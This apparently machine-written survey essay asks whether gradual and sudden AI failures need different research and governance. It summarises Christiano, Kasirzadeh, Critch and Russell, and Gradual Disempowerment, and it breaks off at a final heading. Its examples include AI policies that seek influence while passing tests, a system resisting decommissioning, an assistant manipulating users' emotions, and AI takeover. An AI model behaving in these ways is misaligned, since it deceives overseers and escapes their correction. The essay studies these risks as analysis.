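# Whether gradual and sudden AI failures call for different research and governance responses

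## What separates a gradual AI failure from a sudden one

Writers on AI risk disagree about how a serious failure would unfold. Some expect a gradual failure, in which harm or a loss of human control builds through many steps, none of which would count as a failure alone. For example, a bank might let software decide on loans, later dismiss the staff who reviewed refusals, and later still stop recording the appeals that would have shown the software's mistakes. Others expect a sudden failure, in which one event or a short chain of events causes serious harm in less time than correction normally takes. For example, an AI system might break into an electricity company's network and cut the supply within an hour.

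A developer who fears a sudden failure will test a model for dangerous abilities before release and keep the means to shut it down. Those measures may do little to help the bank's customers, because the software might have passed every test on its first day. The customers need someone with the duty to review refusals and the power to overturn them. Researchers and governments therefore have to decide whether the two kinds of failure call for separate research programmes and separate rules. The terms for them are not yet settled. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk, while others use "gradual disempowerment" for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

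### Intent alignment

Much technical research on AI safety concerns alignment, a word with several meanings. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrow definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), under which a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this property intent alignment.

Christiano's model is a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. She can misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about her employer's tastes. If she buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them, when he actually prefers oranges, Christiano still counts her as aligned. Better information would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned. His definition therefore leaves out the system's knowledge and competence, as well as the question of what the operator ought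 to want. He excluded these problems because he judged many of them much less urgent and thought they would probably need quite different techniques.

He also admitted that the definition was imprecise. "Trying" has no settled meaning for a trained system. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, for example, but it would be wrong to say that this is what a person is trying to achieve. "What the operator wants" is even harder to define. The definition also pairs one system with one operator, which matters for comparing gradual and sudden failures because it leaves out cases where many people each get what they want from their own system but are collectively worse off.

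### Christiano's two stories

Christiano (2019) made a longer argument in *What failure looks like*, posted in March 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. He thought an AI catastrophe would probably differ from the familiar picture, in which a powerful and malicious machine surprises its makers and overpowers everyone else. He told two stories of failure, both set in a world that already uses AI widely.

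The first story starts from the difference between goals people can measure quickly and goals they cannot. For example, someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone trying to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for has no quick measure of success. Machine learning improves by searching through huge numbers of possible actions for ones that succeed, so it widens the gap between how well people can do the two kinds of task. Similarly, reductions in reported crime are easier to measure than reductions in actual crime, and increases in reported satisfaction are easier to measure than improvements in people's lives.

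Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure, and AI strengthens that tendency. A company uses profit as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for value to its customers, and a police force uses complaints and surveys as a proxy for public safety. Under enough optimisation, the proxy stops reflecting the real goal. Profits rise because companies manipulate customers and capture regulators, and complaints fall because the police suppress them. For a while, people notice and fix the measures. As the whole system grows more complex, fixing them becomes too difficult for human reasoning, so people leave that work to trial and error too, again guided by an easily measured target.

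People in this story may never agree that things have gone wrong. Many feel uneasy, but for a time they do get richer, and informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Eventually human intentions no longer steer society, an outcome Christiano called "going out with a whimper".

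Christiano's second story concerns what training may select for. Training searches through many policies, the internal rules by which a system chooses what to do, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence, and the score alone can't distinguish it from a policy that simply pursues the intended goal. Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. He was worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured because training proceeds by small changes, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

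Once such policies survive training, tests of good behaviour can make matters worse, since they reward whatever looks good to the tester. Early on, the systems offer useful services and sensible advice. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law enforcement system resists being decommissioned. Society grows more dependent on the systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have less to gain from good behaviour. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some systems fail, their failure disrupts others, and the breakdown spreads too fast for anyone to correct. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", and he added a quieter variant in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

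### One cause for both

Christiano presented the two stories as the most important problems that would follow if people failed to solve intent alignment. The influence-seeking systems in the second story become established in the world that the slow story describes, and he saw no "clean line" between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. If AI advanced very quickly, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside a single laboratory instead of across the world.

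A commenter on the post later quoted a clarification in which Christiano goes further. He treats the catastrophic versions of the slow story as a subset, or a framing, of misaligned power-seeking, which he names as the main way the problem becomes permanent. Accepting this account gives a reader reason to fund alignment research against both slow and sudden failures, but no reason to split that research in two, although people often treat the failures as separate dangers.

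*What failure looks like* contains less about governance, but two of its points bear on the choice of response. Christiano doubted that unaided humans could withstand a cascade of automation failures without a large and expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines. Reducing that dependence falls outside alignment research, and it would also help with a gradual failure. He also feared that society would wait for a clear warning before acting, and that fixing small failures might prevent the medium-sized ones that would have served as the warning. If so, a sudden failure could follow a period in which every visible sign was improving.

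Both stories are thought experiments, not evidence that either failure will happen. Their author did not think either was the most likely outcome. In the discussion, he wrote that in his median case he expected people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he guessed that alignment failures make the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

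### Objections from the discussion

In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman objected that its phrasing misled readers about how the stories end. A Vox journalist had read the slow story as one in which humans become irrelevant but AI never seizes power by force. Shulman held that AI systems in conflict with humanity would come to control the means of coercion however the failure unfolded. Christiano agreed that he had misdescribed the end state. More importantly, he conceded that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, with a forcible takeover perhaps a year or so later, because he expected dangerous AI to arrive shortly before an extremely rapid transformation of the world. He had focused on the slow phase because he thought it was people's last chance to change course.

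Given this reply, the whimper may be gradual only in the sense that no single step looks like the failure. If it lasts a year, institutions would have little time to respond, and rules that depend on annual reviews or a change of government would come too late.

Shulman also argued that the conditions in between were unstable. People with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who could no longer undo the damage would eventually lose almost everything. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected AI to strengthen human reasoning along with everything else, which might solve the slow problem by default. Both arguments assume that the people in charge would want the repair and would recognise a good one. A commenter, SoerenMind, argued that somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them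 to solve alignment. The plan would therefore work best where humans could check the answers, and in that case supervision would have been fairly easy anyway.

Two commenters doubted that the slow story was about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it described the future or current events. Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations have always chased what is easy to measure and have usually kept influence-seekers in check to some degree, and he asked why AI should make things worse. Christiano answered that machine learning today mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, though he agreed that AI need not work this way. The objection has merit, and to the extent that the slow story describes an old institutional problem happening faster, institutional remedies such as audit and appeal deserve attention whether or not anyone solves intent alignment.

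Richard Ngo argued against the second story that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police one another. He noted that every world leader could in theory launch a coup on the same day, but that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai replied by citing the Chinese Warlord Era, when many commanders broke away at around the same time without any strong agreement. Ngo thought coordination looked difficult for systems as powerful as companies but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. When he later revisited the post, he lowered his confidence in the scenario because its description of cascading failures did not distinguish between shocks that society could recover from and those it could not.

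Dai listed dangers that the post left out, among them AI propaganda that drives people effectively insane and economies that a single AI comes to run. Christiano said some of these would make his own scenarios worse and others were separate problems unrelated to intent alignment. Dai's most useful question was what anyone should do differently depending on which category a danger falls into, and Christiano did not answer it.

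### Other ways to divide the field

A month before Christiano's post, two political scientists proposed a division that does come with advice. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually sorted risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses one to do harm. Both labels focus on the last step before the harm, and so on the engineer who could have been more careful or the criminal who could have been stopped. They added a third perspective, structure, for cases in which the danger would be about the same if any one of those people had acted differently. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

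Zwetsloot and Dafoe's chief example is the death of a person struck by one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash took seconds, but the pressure that made it likely had begun well before. Better engineering might have helped, but so might a rule that removed the incentive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that social scientists and historians should join the engineers who study AI risk.

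Structural risks can also lead to sudden failures, however. In one of the pair's scenarios, AI improves the tracking of hidden missiles and submarines over years, until a state fears for its ability to strike back. That fear pushes it to escalate early in a crisis, and war starts within days. The line between structural risks and accidents is also disputed. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong post, Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas to him "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier classifications, shows that the literature consistently attributes misuse to humans acting on purpose, and unfair discrimination mostly to AI systems acting without intent. For many other kinds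 of risk, authors differ on who or what causes the harm and whether anyone intends it.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort risks by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are united, and whether they act deliberately. Their six types are harm for which no one in particular is responsible, effects larger than the makers expected, effects worse than the makers expected, indifference by the makers, the use of AI as a weapon by criminals, and its use as a weapon by states. They illustrate most of the types with short stories, which show that accountability has little to do with how quickly a failure happens.

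For instance, they class both the 2010 "flash crash" and a fictional future called the "Production Web" as cases of diffuse responsibility. In the flash crash, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and US share prices collapsed within minutes, after which people stepped in and reversed the damage. In the Production Web, competing companies automate their management, then trade mainly with other automated companies because these respond faster, and eventually form a closed circle of production that needs no human input. Auditors find no paper trail they can follow. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human interests, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them.

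In other stories in the collection, a single company causes the slow harm. In Critch and Russell's "Cynical Email Helper", a company trains a writing assistant on how often users send the messages it suggests. Users send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous about the recipient, so it learns to make them nervous. Years pass before people notice that they have become more secretive and more easily offended. The cause is a failure of alignment in one product, and its makers come to wish they had asked users how they felt about their email. A better measure and someone to check it would have been enough, without a new institution. For the Production Web, by contrast, Critch and Russell call for bodies that can monitor interactions among many companies' systems, since no single company might notice the harm or have a duty to prevent it.

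Ze Shen Chin of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the most direct comparison of gradual and sudden failures in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Chin rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions and draws a causal path for each. In a sudden loss of control, one highly capable AI acts competently and causes disaster directly. In a gradual loss, many systems and people interact and cause disaster through feedback and accumulated weakness, without anyone intending it. The ratings are rough, because Chin rates the AI's competence in the gradual case as variable in the discussion but as competent in the closing summary.

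Chin concludes that the two paths call for intervention at different points. The main measures against sudden loss fall to the developer, who should halt work when a model comes close to dangerous levels of automated research. For gradual loss, Chin expects much of the work to come after companies have started using the systems. Chin's gradual path starts with AI that is good at many ordinary tasks, continues as workers are displaced, and ends with people who cannot afford to live. Almost everyone wants AI that can do those tasks, so there is little case for blocking it, and society has to manage how the technology spreads and see that people's needs are met.

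The argument is sound for that path but weaker as a general rule about slow failures. The email assistant also did its damage over years, and its makers could have corrected it upstream by changing what they trained it on. Chin's example calls for a downstream response mainly because the capability is welcome and the causes are many; the slowness of the failure matters little. Chin also regards upstream measures as necessary for good risk management, though insufficient by themselves.

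### What the word "gradual" combines

Chin's historical precedent for gradual loss of control is the same flash crash. The market fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, but the move to automated trading that made the fall possible had taken years. The crash can correctly be classed as either sudden or gradual, because the word "gradual" covers at least four properties: a slow onset, weak warning signs, many causes and slow harm. The stories and the crash combine these properties in different ways.

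| Case | Onset | Warning signs | Causes | Pace of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You get what you measure" | Step by step | Vague unease while the indicators look good | Many systems and institutions | Slow, with no clear turning point |
| Influence-seeking systems | Step by step | Small failures, perhaps none of medium size | Many systems | Rapid cascade |
| Cynical Email Helper | Years | A pattern that people miss for years | One company's product | Slow |
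| Flash crash of 2010 | Years of growing automation | None in either account | Algorithms of many firms | Minutes |

A slow onset gives people time to respond, provided that someone is watching. Weak warning signs take that advantage away, and sudden failures can have them too. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973, which the plotters prepared in secret. When a failure has many causes, it is hard to hold anyone responsible or to find the one change that would help. Slow harm is hard to notice at all, although ordinary regulation can sometimes control it. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, which is harmful in amounts too small for diners to notice and which regulators control by testing.

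So an argument for separate treatment has to name the property it relies on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closest to the general case. They describe two causal chains. In the first, a hazardous use of AI leads to spreading damage and then to a catastrophe from which people fail to recover. In the second, people hand over authority, human agency erodes, and the loss of influence becomes permanent, possibly without any disaster. They hold that different mechanisms need not share causes or safeguards, which conflicts with Christiano's claim of a single cause. Their analysis is conceptual and assigns no probabilities, so it shows that either chain can occur without the other, but not how often this happens. Real failures can help show how often.

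### Four questions for real cases

Gradual and sudden failures differ in how much time passes between the first detectable sign and serious harm. For anyone trying to intervene, this interval matters more than the speed of the harm itself. A crash that takes seconds may follow months of complaints, as the pressure on Uber's engineers suggests. When the interval is long, the task is to get people to act on what they can already see, but only precautions taken in advance can help when it is close to zero.

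If investigators can trace a failure to one system or release, the developer is a natural place to intervene, through testing before release or a recall afterwards. If the harm came from many systems, each working as its owner wished, testing any one of them could show no problem.

The people responsible for preventing an AI failure may not be the ones with the power to stop it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which surveyed 272 experts over several rounds. For most risks, the experts assigned primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That is a judgement about who ought to act, and the study adds that, without outside constraints, the actors most responsible have structural reasons not to. Examining a particular failure can show who had the information, the authority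 and a motive to use them at the time.

Failures also differ in whether people can reverse the loss. People undid the damage of the flash crash, but in the Production Web scenario they could not switch off the companies that fed and housed them. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the possibility of recovery as separate from the size of the harm. In the slow chain they describe, handing over authority becomes an existential loss only once people have no realistic way to take it back.

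## A proposal to govern the two kinds of risk by different means

If gradual and sudden failures lead to catastrophe in different ways, governments may need different means of preventing each. Kasirzadeh reached this conclusion in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025. The paper considers only existential risks, in which humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential to thrive.

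### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Kasirzadeh calls the conventional view the decisive hypothesis. It locates the danger in abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or irreversible decline. The usual cause is a superintelligence, an AI system whose abilities surpass those of people. Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without any malice, such a system might kill people to stop them switching it off and take over the world's resources for its factories. Toby Ord, another philosopher, closely ties existential catastrophe to a single event, calling it "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh acknowledges that a growing number of researchers do not share this view.

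Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers already study most of these disruptions, such as misinformation, mass surveillance and job losses, as social or ethical risks. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together change the climate.

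She compares the two paths using systems analysis, the study of how a disturbance in one part of a network affects the rest, and finds three differences.

| | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, through every important system | Along particular routes between clusters of systems |
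| How catastrophe develops | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Disruptions interact and gradually wear down resilience |

On the decisive path, the superintelligence speeds up its own progress, because acquiring more computers makes it better at acquiring everything else, and no opposing force slows it down. On the accumulative path, no single system becomes that powerful. Fake news might weaken trust in government, for instance, which would make it harder for the government to respond when automation puts people out of work.

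These contrasts link the number of causes to the speed of the failure, but that link did not hold in either the flash crash or the story of the email assistant. Kasirzadeh allows that there may be paths to catastrophe other than her two.

Other researchers have taken up the distinction. Chin defines gradual loss of control in nearly the same words as her accumulative hypothesis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and counts mass unemployment and the concentration of power as accumulative.

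### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids and communications. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, and people censor themselves in case someone is watching.

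Civilisation survives all of this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services and bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Protests and riots follow, and the divisions left by years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Minor errors in AI systems become serious in the disorder and spread to healthcare and communications. Governments are too occupied with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Recovery becomes extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

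The story has a weakness even as an illustration. Kasirzadeh writes that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could set off the collapse, but the disturbance in the story is a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents. Such an attack would do grave harm to a healthy society too, so the reader cannot tell how much of the collapse to blame on the years of erosion and how much on the attack.

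### Central control and sector monitors

Kasirzadeh argues that the two kinds of risk need different but complementary governance. For decisive risk, she calls for centralised control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, including international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict development protocols and coordinated emergency response. She reasons that a superintelligence could affect every system so rapidly that only a unified authority could react in time.

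For accumulative risk, she calls for distributed monitoring by a network of oversight bodies. Each would watch one sector and share data with the others about emerging patterns of risk, much as financial regulators track threats to the whole financial system. Together they would need to detect when accumulated disruptions were approaching a critical threshold. A tiered framework would combine this monitoring with centralised oversight of advanced AI development. It would use existing institutions and add the capacity to track how risks accumulate.

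Kasirzadeh does not want research divided in the same way. She argues that separate groups now study social and existential risks with their own terms and methods, so dangers that fall between the two fields can build up unnoticed. She cites a 2023 interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that the worries of Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics, were not "existentially serious" like his own. If social harms can compound into an existential one, that separation is a mistake. She therefore asks researchers to give equal attention to how a superintelligence might fail and to how social risks combine. She also expects methods developed for one kind of risk to help with the other. Interpretability, the effort to understand how an AI system reaches its outputs, began with social risks and is now used in work on existential ones.

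Kasirzadeh's brief proposal gives the two tiers unequal powers. The central authority can impose development protocols. The sector bodies monitor, share data and detect problems, but she does not say what they could order anyone to do. In the earlier example of the bank, a monitor without the power to overturn refusals could only have recorded that they were rising. She also leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie to later work.

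### Where the two responses meet

Kasirzadeh gives good reason to think that the two paths offer different places to intervene, but a response designed for one may also work on the other. Her slow, accumulative path ends in a sudden event, which in the perfect storm scenario is a cyberattack. Strict central control of advanced AI might have prevented that attack, and so stopped the accumulative path at its last step, if the attackers' system was advanced enough for the controls to apply.

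Her own comparisons with nuclear weapons support this reading. She models the governance of decisive risk on non-proliferation, but she also uses the steady build-up of nuclear weapons to illustrate how accumulative risk grows, because each addition slightly raises global tension. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes global crises in general as the product of slow-moving stresses and one or more fast-moving triggers, which together push a system out of its established equilibrium. If that description is right, a response can address the stresses, the triggers or both.

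The responses might also interfere with each other. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) had earlier urged researchers to study society's vulnerabilities as well as the hazards that threaten it, and warned that a focus on direct hazards could leave humanity more susceptible to indirect ones. A government might, for example, put all its AI specialists into one agency that inspects the most advanced models, leaving none for bank or hospital regulators.

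### A toy model of erosion and shock

A toy model, which is not Kasirzadeh's and uses invented numbers, can show how the responses interact. Suppose that a society's resilience starts at 100 points. Each year disruptions remove 4 points and repair restores 1, for a net loss of 3. A shock removes 60 points at once, and society collapses permanently if none are left. After 13 years resilience is at 61, so society would barely survive the shock. After 14 years it is at 58, and from then on the same shock would cause collapse.

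Suppose central control halves the shock to 30 points. Resilience does not fall that low until year 24. If sector regulators instead halve the erosion to 2 points a year, the net loss is 1 point a year, and the original shock does not become fatal until year 40. With both measures, the smaller shock does not become fatal until year 70.

Slowing the erosion therefore postpones by 26 years the first year in which the shock would be fatal, and weakening the shock postpones it by 10. The table gives that year under different assumptions and shows that the result depends heavily on them.

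| Assumption | No new measures | Shock halved | Erosion halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 | 24 | 40 |
| No repair | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Shock of 90 instead of 60 | 4 | 19 | 10 |
| Each 10 points already lost add 1 point a year to erosion | 9 | 13 | 23 |

Slowing erosion has the advantage mostly because repair continues at 1 point a year, so halving the erosion cuts the net loss by two-thirds. Without repair, slowing erosion and weakening the shock do almost equally well. The size of the shock matters even more. Against a shock of 90, weakening the shock gives society more time than slowing erosion does, and a shock of 100 would be fatal on the first day, however well society had looked after itself. That last case is Kasirzadeh's decisive risk. In this model, her two hypotheses therefore lie on a single scale, and the case for central control gets stronger as the shock gets larger.

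The fourth row is closer to her description, in which each disruption makes the next harder to correct. Every date comes sooner, though slowing the erosion still helps more. Real thresholds could be sharper or harder to recover from. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a formal model in which people lose some of their ability to adapt when AI replaces their own exploration. Below a critical level of AI use, people who are capable enough can keep that ability high. Once the ability falls below a minimum, it keeps declining even at a level of AI use that more capable people could sustain, so a modest cut in use would come too late. In the simulations of collapsing and recovering civilisations in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), small changes in how fast a civilisation depleted its resources made a large difference near sharp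 thresholds and very little elsewhere.

The toy model also leaves out how often shocks occur. It gives the year in which society becomes vulnerable, but collapse requires a shock after that. Central control could make shocks rarer, which would lower the risk in every later year without changing that date. The model leaves out costs too. Halving the erosion might mean changing how thousands of organisations use AI, while halving the size of the shock might mean strengthening a few power grids.

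Some measures do not fit clearly into either of Kasirzadeh's tiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. One example is designing critical services so that people can keep them running when AI systems fail because of an attack, an error or unexpected behaviour. An electricity company with staff who can run the grid by hand would be better prepared for both gradual and sudden failures, except for a shock so large that no preparation would help.

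### Whether collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to the accumulative hypothesis. The first is that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover, so the breakdown she describes would not be an existential catastrophe. She replies that past civilisations were far less connected than the modern world. COVID-19 began as a regional health crisis and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide, and a collapse in one sector could now spread the same way.

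The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread across the world, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, as Kasirzadeh's definition requires. Connected societies can also help each other, with regions that escape the worst supporting the rest. Kasirzadeh partly addresses this difficulty by saying that a weaker version of her view, about accumulative catastrophic risk, could also unify governance. A government would have ample reason to prevent a global collapse that lasted fifty years, so the case for sector monitors holds even if the reply on permanence fails.

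### Whether anyone could track it

The other objection is that nobody could follow the combined effects of so many small disruptions, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing or reducing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI affects society. Once researchers recognise the connections, they can build monitoring systems to measure compounding effects and look for early signs of instability. She concedes that this monitoring needs significant development and recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

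In her reply, she explains why tracking would be valuable but offers little evidence that it is possible. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why tracking is hard. First, a gradual change in a user's confidence may leave no record, whereas a dangerous answer from a chatbot leaves one that anyone can inspect. Second, causes are difficult to separate. If someone becomes lonelier while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. Third, researchers must choose which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average can hide serious harm to one group. Li and colleagues argue that these difficulties call for better studies and are not evidence that the risk is absent. They also argue that events and slow patterns can overlap,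 since a slow pattern can include recognisable incidents and contribute to a later catastrophe.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggests a more practical approach in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), which treats financial crises as the standard example of accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system withstood shocks until reserves fell past a tipping point. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden change in financial conditions. In the terms of the toy model, a stress test measures the resilience that remains, so regulators don't have to trace every cause of weakness or add up each year's losses. Vredenburgh notes that researchers have not yet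 developed comparable tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

### Waiting for a warning

Vredenburgh uses the distinction to challenge *AI Survival Stories*, which sets out ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, a serious accident turns the public against AI and leads to a ban. She accepts that this could work against decisive risk but thinks it is less likely to work against some accumulative risks, because the system may absorb every shock until it is too weak to survive the next one, as the banks did. If she is right, governments cannot rely on accidents as a warning that slow erosion has become dangerous.

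Vredenburgh is also doubtful about acting in advance. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle permits adding one more AI system to one more hospital, because doing so adds almost no risk and may bring benefits. But it might forbid all such decisions taken together, and it does not specify whether to assess them individually or together. Vredenburgh points out that decisive risk can also build up this way, since each slightly more advanced model adds only a little to the chance of extinction. A regulator who judges one model at a time could therefore miss either kind of risk.

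Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose article Kasirzadeh was answering, replied that the ideal form of the principle would still require a ban at some point. They argued that this year's development makes next year's more likely and harder to undo, and that a careful decision-maker would count that effect. The risk would also rise each year until it exceeded the level the principle allowed. They admitted that in practice it is hard to tell when that has happened. Kasirzadeh's proposal has the same gap, because she asks monitors to detect an approaching threshold without saying where it is. Cappelen and colleagues also observed that AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity suddenly, which would fit both of her categories.

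### Resistance and conflict

All these arguments assume that society keeps weakening unless a regulator steps in. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences disputes that assumption in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). The paper criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Jedlička objects that both scenarios include positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the next, but omit the negative feedback that would slow the process down, and that they treat people as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe.

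Jedlička expects people to organise, as they have before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, screenwriters in the United States went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of employment protection and social security, may absorb job losses better than the United States. He uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI provokes a social response strong enough to redirect its development.

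The criticism is largely fair, though "only" is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes local recoveries, and she asks in a note when negative feedback could no longer contain the damage. In her account of surveillance, citizens also resist being watched, but this makes things worse because governments respond by watching them more closely.

The toy model's result changes if people respond to the damage. Suppose that every 10 points of lost resilience add 1 point a year to repair. Resilience then falls more and more slowly and levels off just above 70, so a shock of 60 never becomes fatal, even though nobody has reduced either the shock or the causes of erosion. A shock of 80 would still become fatal in year 11, so central control would be necessary against shocks that large.

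The historical evidence only partly supports such a strong response. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Cappelen and colleagues considered whether unrest over automation might lead to a ban on AI, and found that such unrest had usually caused temporary delays. Their one lasting example is minor. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law partly inspired by worries about automation. They add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another.

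Conflict may also reduce resilience instead of restoring it. Jedlička writes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and he accepts that a society might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning. Such unrest would be sudden but have gradual causes, so sector monitors would have to watch for public anger as well as faults in AI systems.

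## Gradual disempowerment and whether aligned AI would prevent it

Jedlička doubts that people would passively accept losing their influence. Other critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* ask whether people would lose it at all if every AI system did what its operator wanted. The paper, which first appeared in January 2025, argues that they could. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the same case in *Position* at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. If that is right, solving intent alignment would not prevent every gradual failure, and Christiano's single cause would account for only part of the danger.

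### The argument in six claims

The paper's first claim is that markets, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but are not guaranteed to keep doing so. Its second claim is that they serve people because people control them, both explicitly and implicitly. People exercise explicit control when they vote or boycott a company they dislike. They have implicit control because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A mining company that keeps killing its miners will struggle to hire more, regardless of the law, and a general who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on their willingness to shoot. People easily overlook this implicit control because no society has yet had to do without it.

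The third claim is that AI could weaken both forms of control by replacing human labour and thinking. The owner of a mine run by machines, for example, would not have to worry about miners leaving. People would still vote and buy things, but without wages they would have less to spend, and they may be unable to understand laws that AI systems draft and apply. The fourth claim is that some institutions already profit from outcomes that are bad for people, and AI would help them pursue those profits. For example, a company that earns more when its customers are addicted could use AI to find out what each customer cannot resist.

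The fifth claim is that failures in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. Today each can correct the others. For example, governments regulate companies, and newspapers embarrass governments. But companies also spend money on lobbying and the media, so a loss of human influence over the economy could spread to politics and culture. Fixing the problem in one of these areas can also move it to another. If AI took everyone's job and the government taxed AI companies to support them, people would have an income but would depend on the government for all of it.

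The final claim is that people could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an existential catastrophe because it would be permanent. It could even lead to extinction, since people need land, energy and food that AI-run companies might use more profitably.

When Kulveit shared *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked in a comment whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost influence to other humans and kept the protection of the law. Barnett's question also depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, which the six claims do not address.

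Fabien Roger made a different complaint in the LessWrong comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He wanted more concrete scenarios and more support for the factual claims. He found such support in only a few places, including the discussion of rentier states, which live on income from natural resources such as oil.

### A state that does not need its taxpayers

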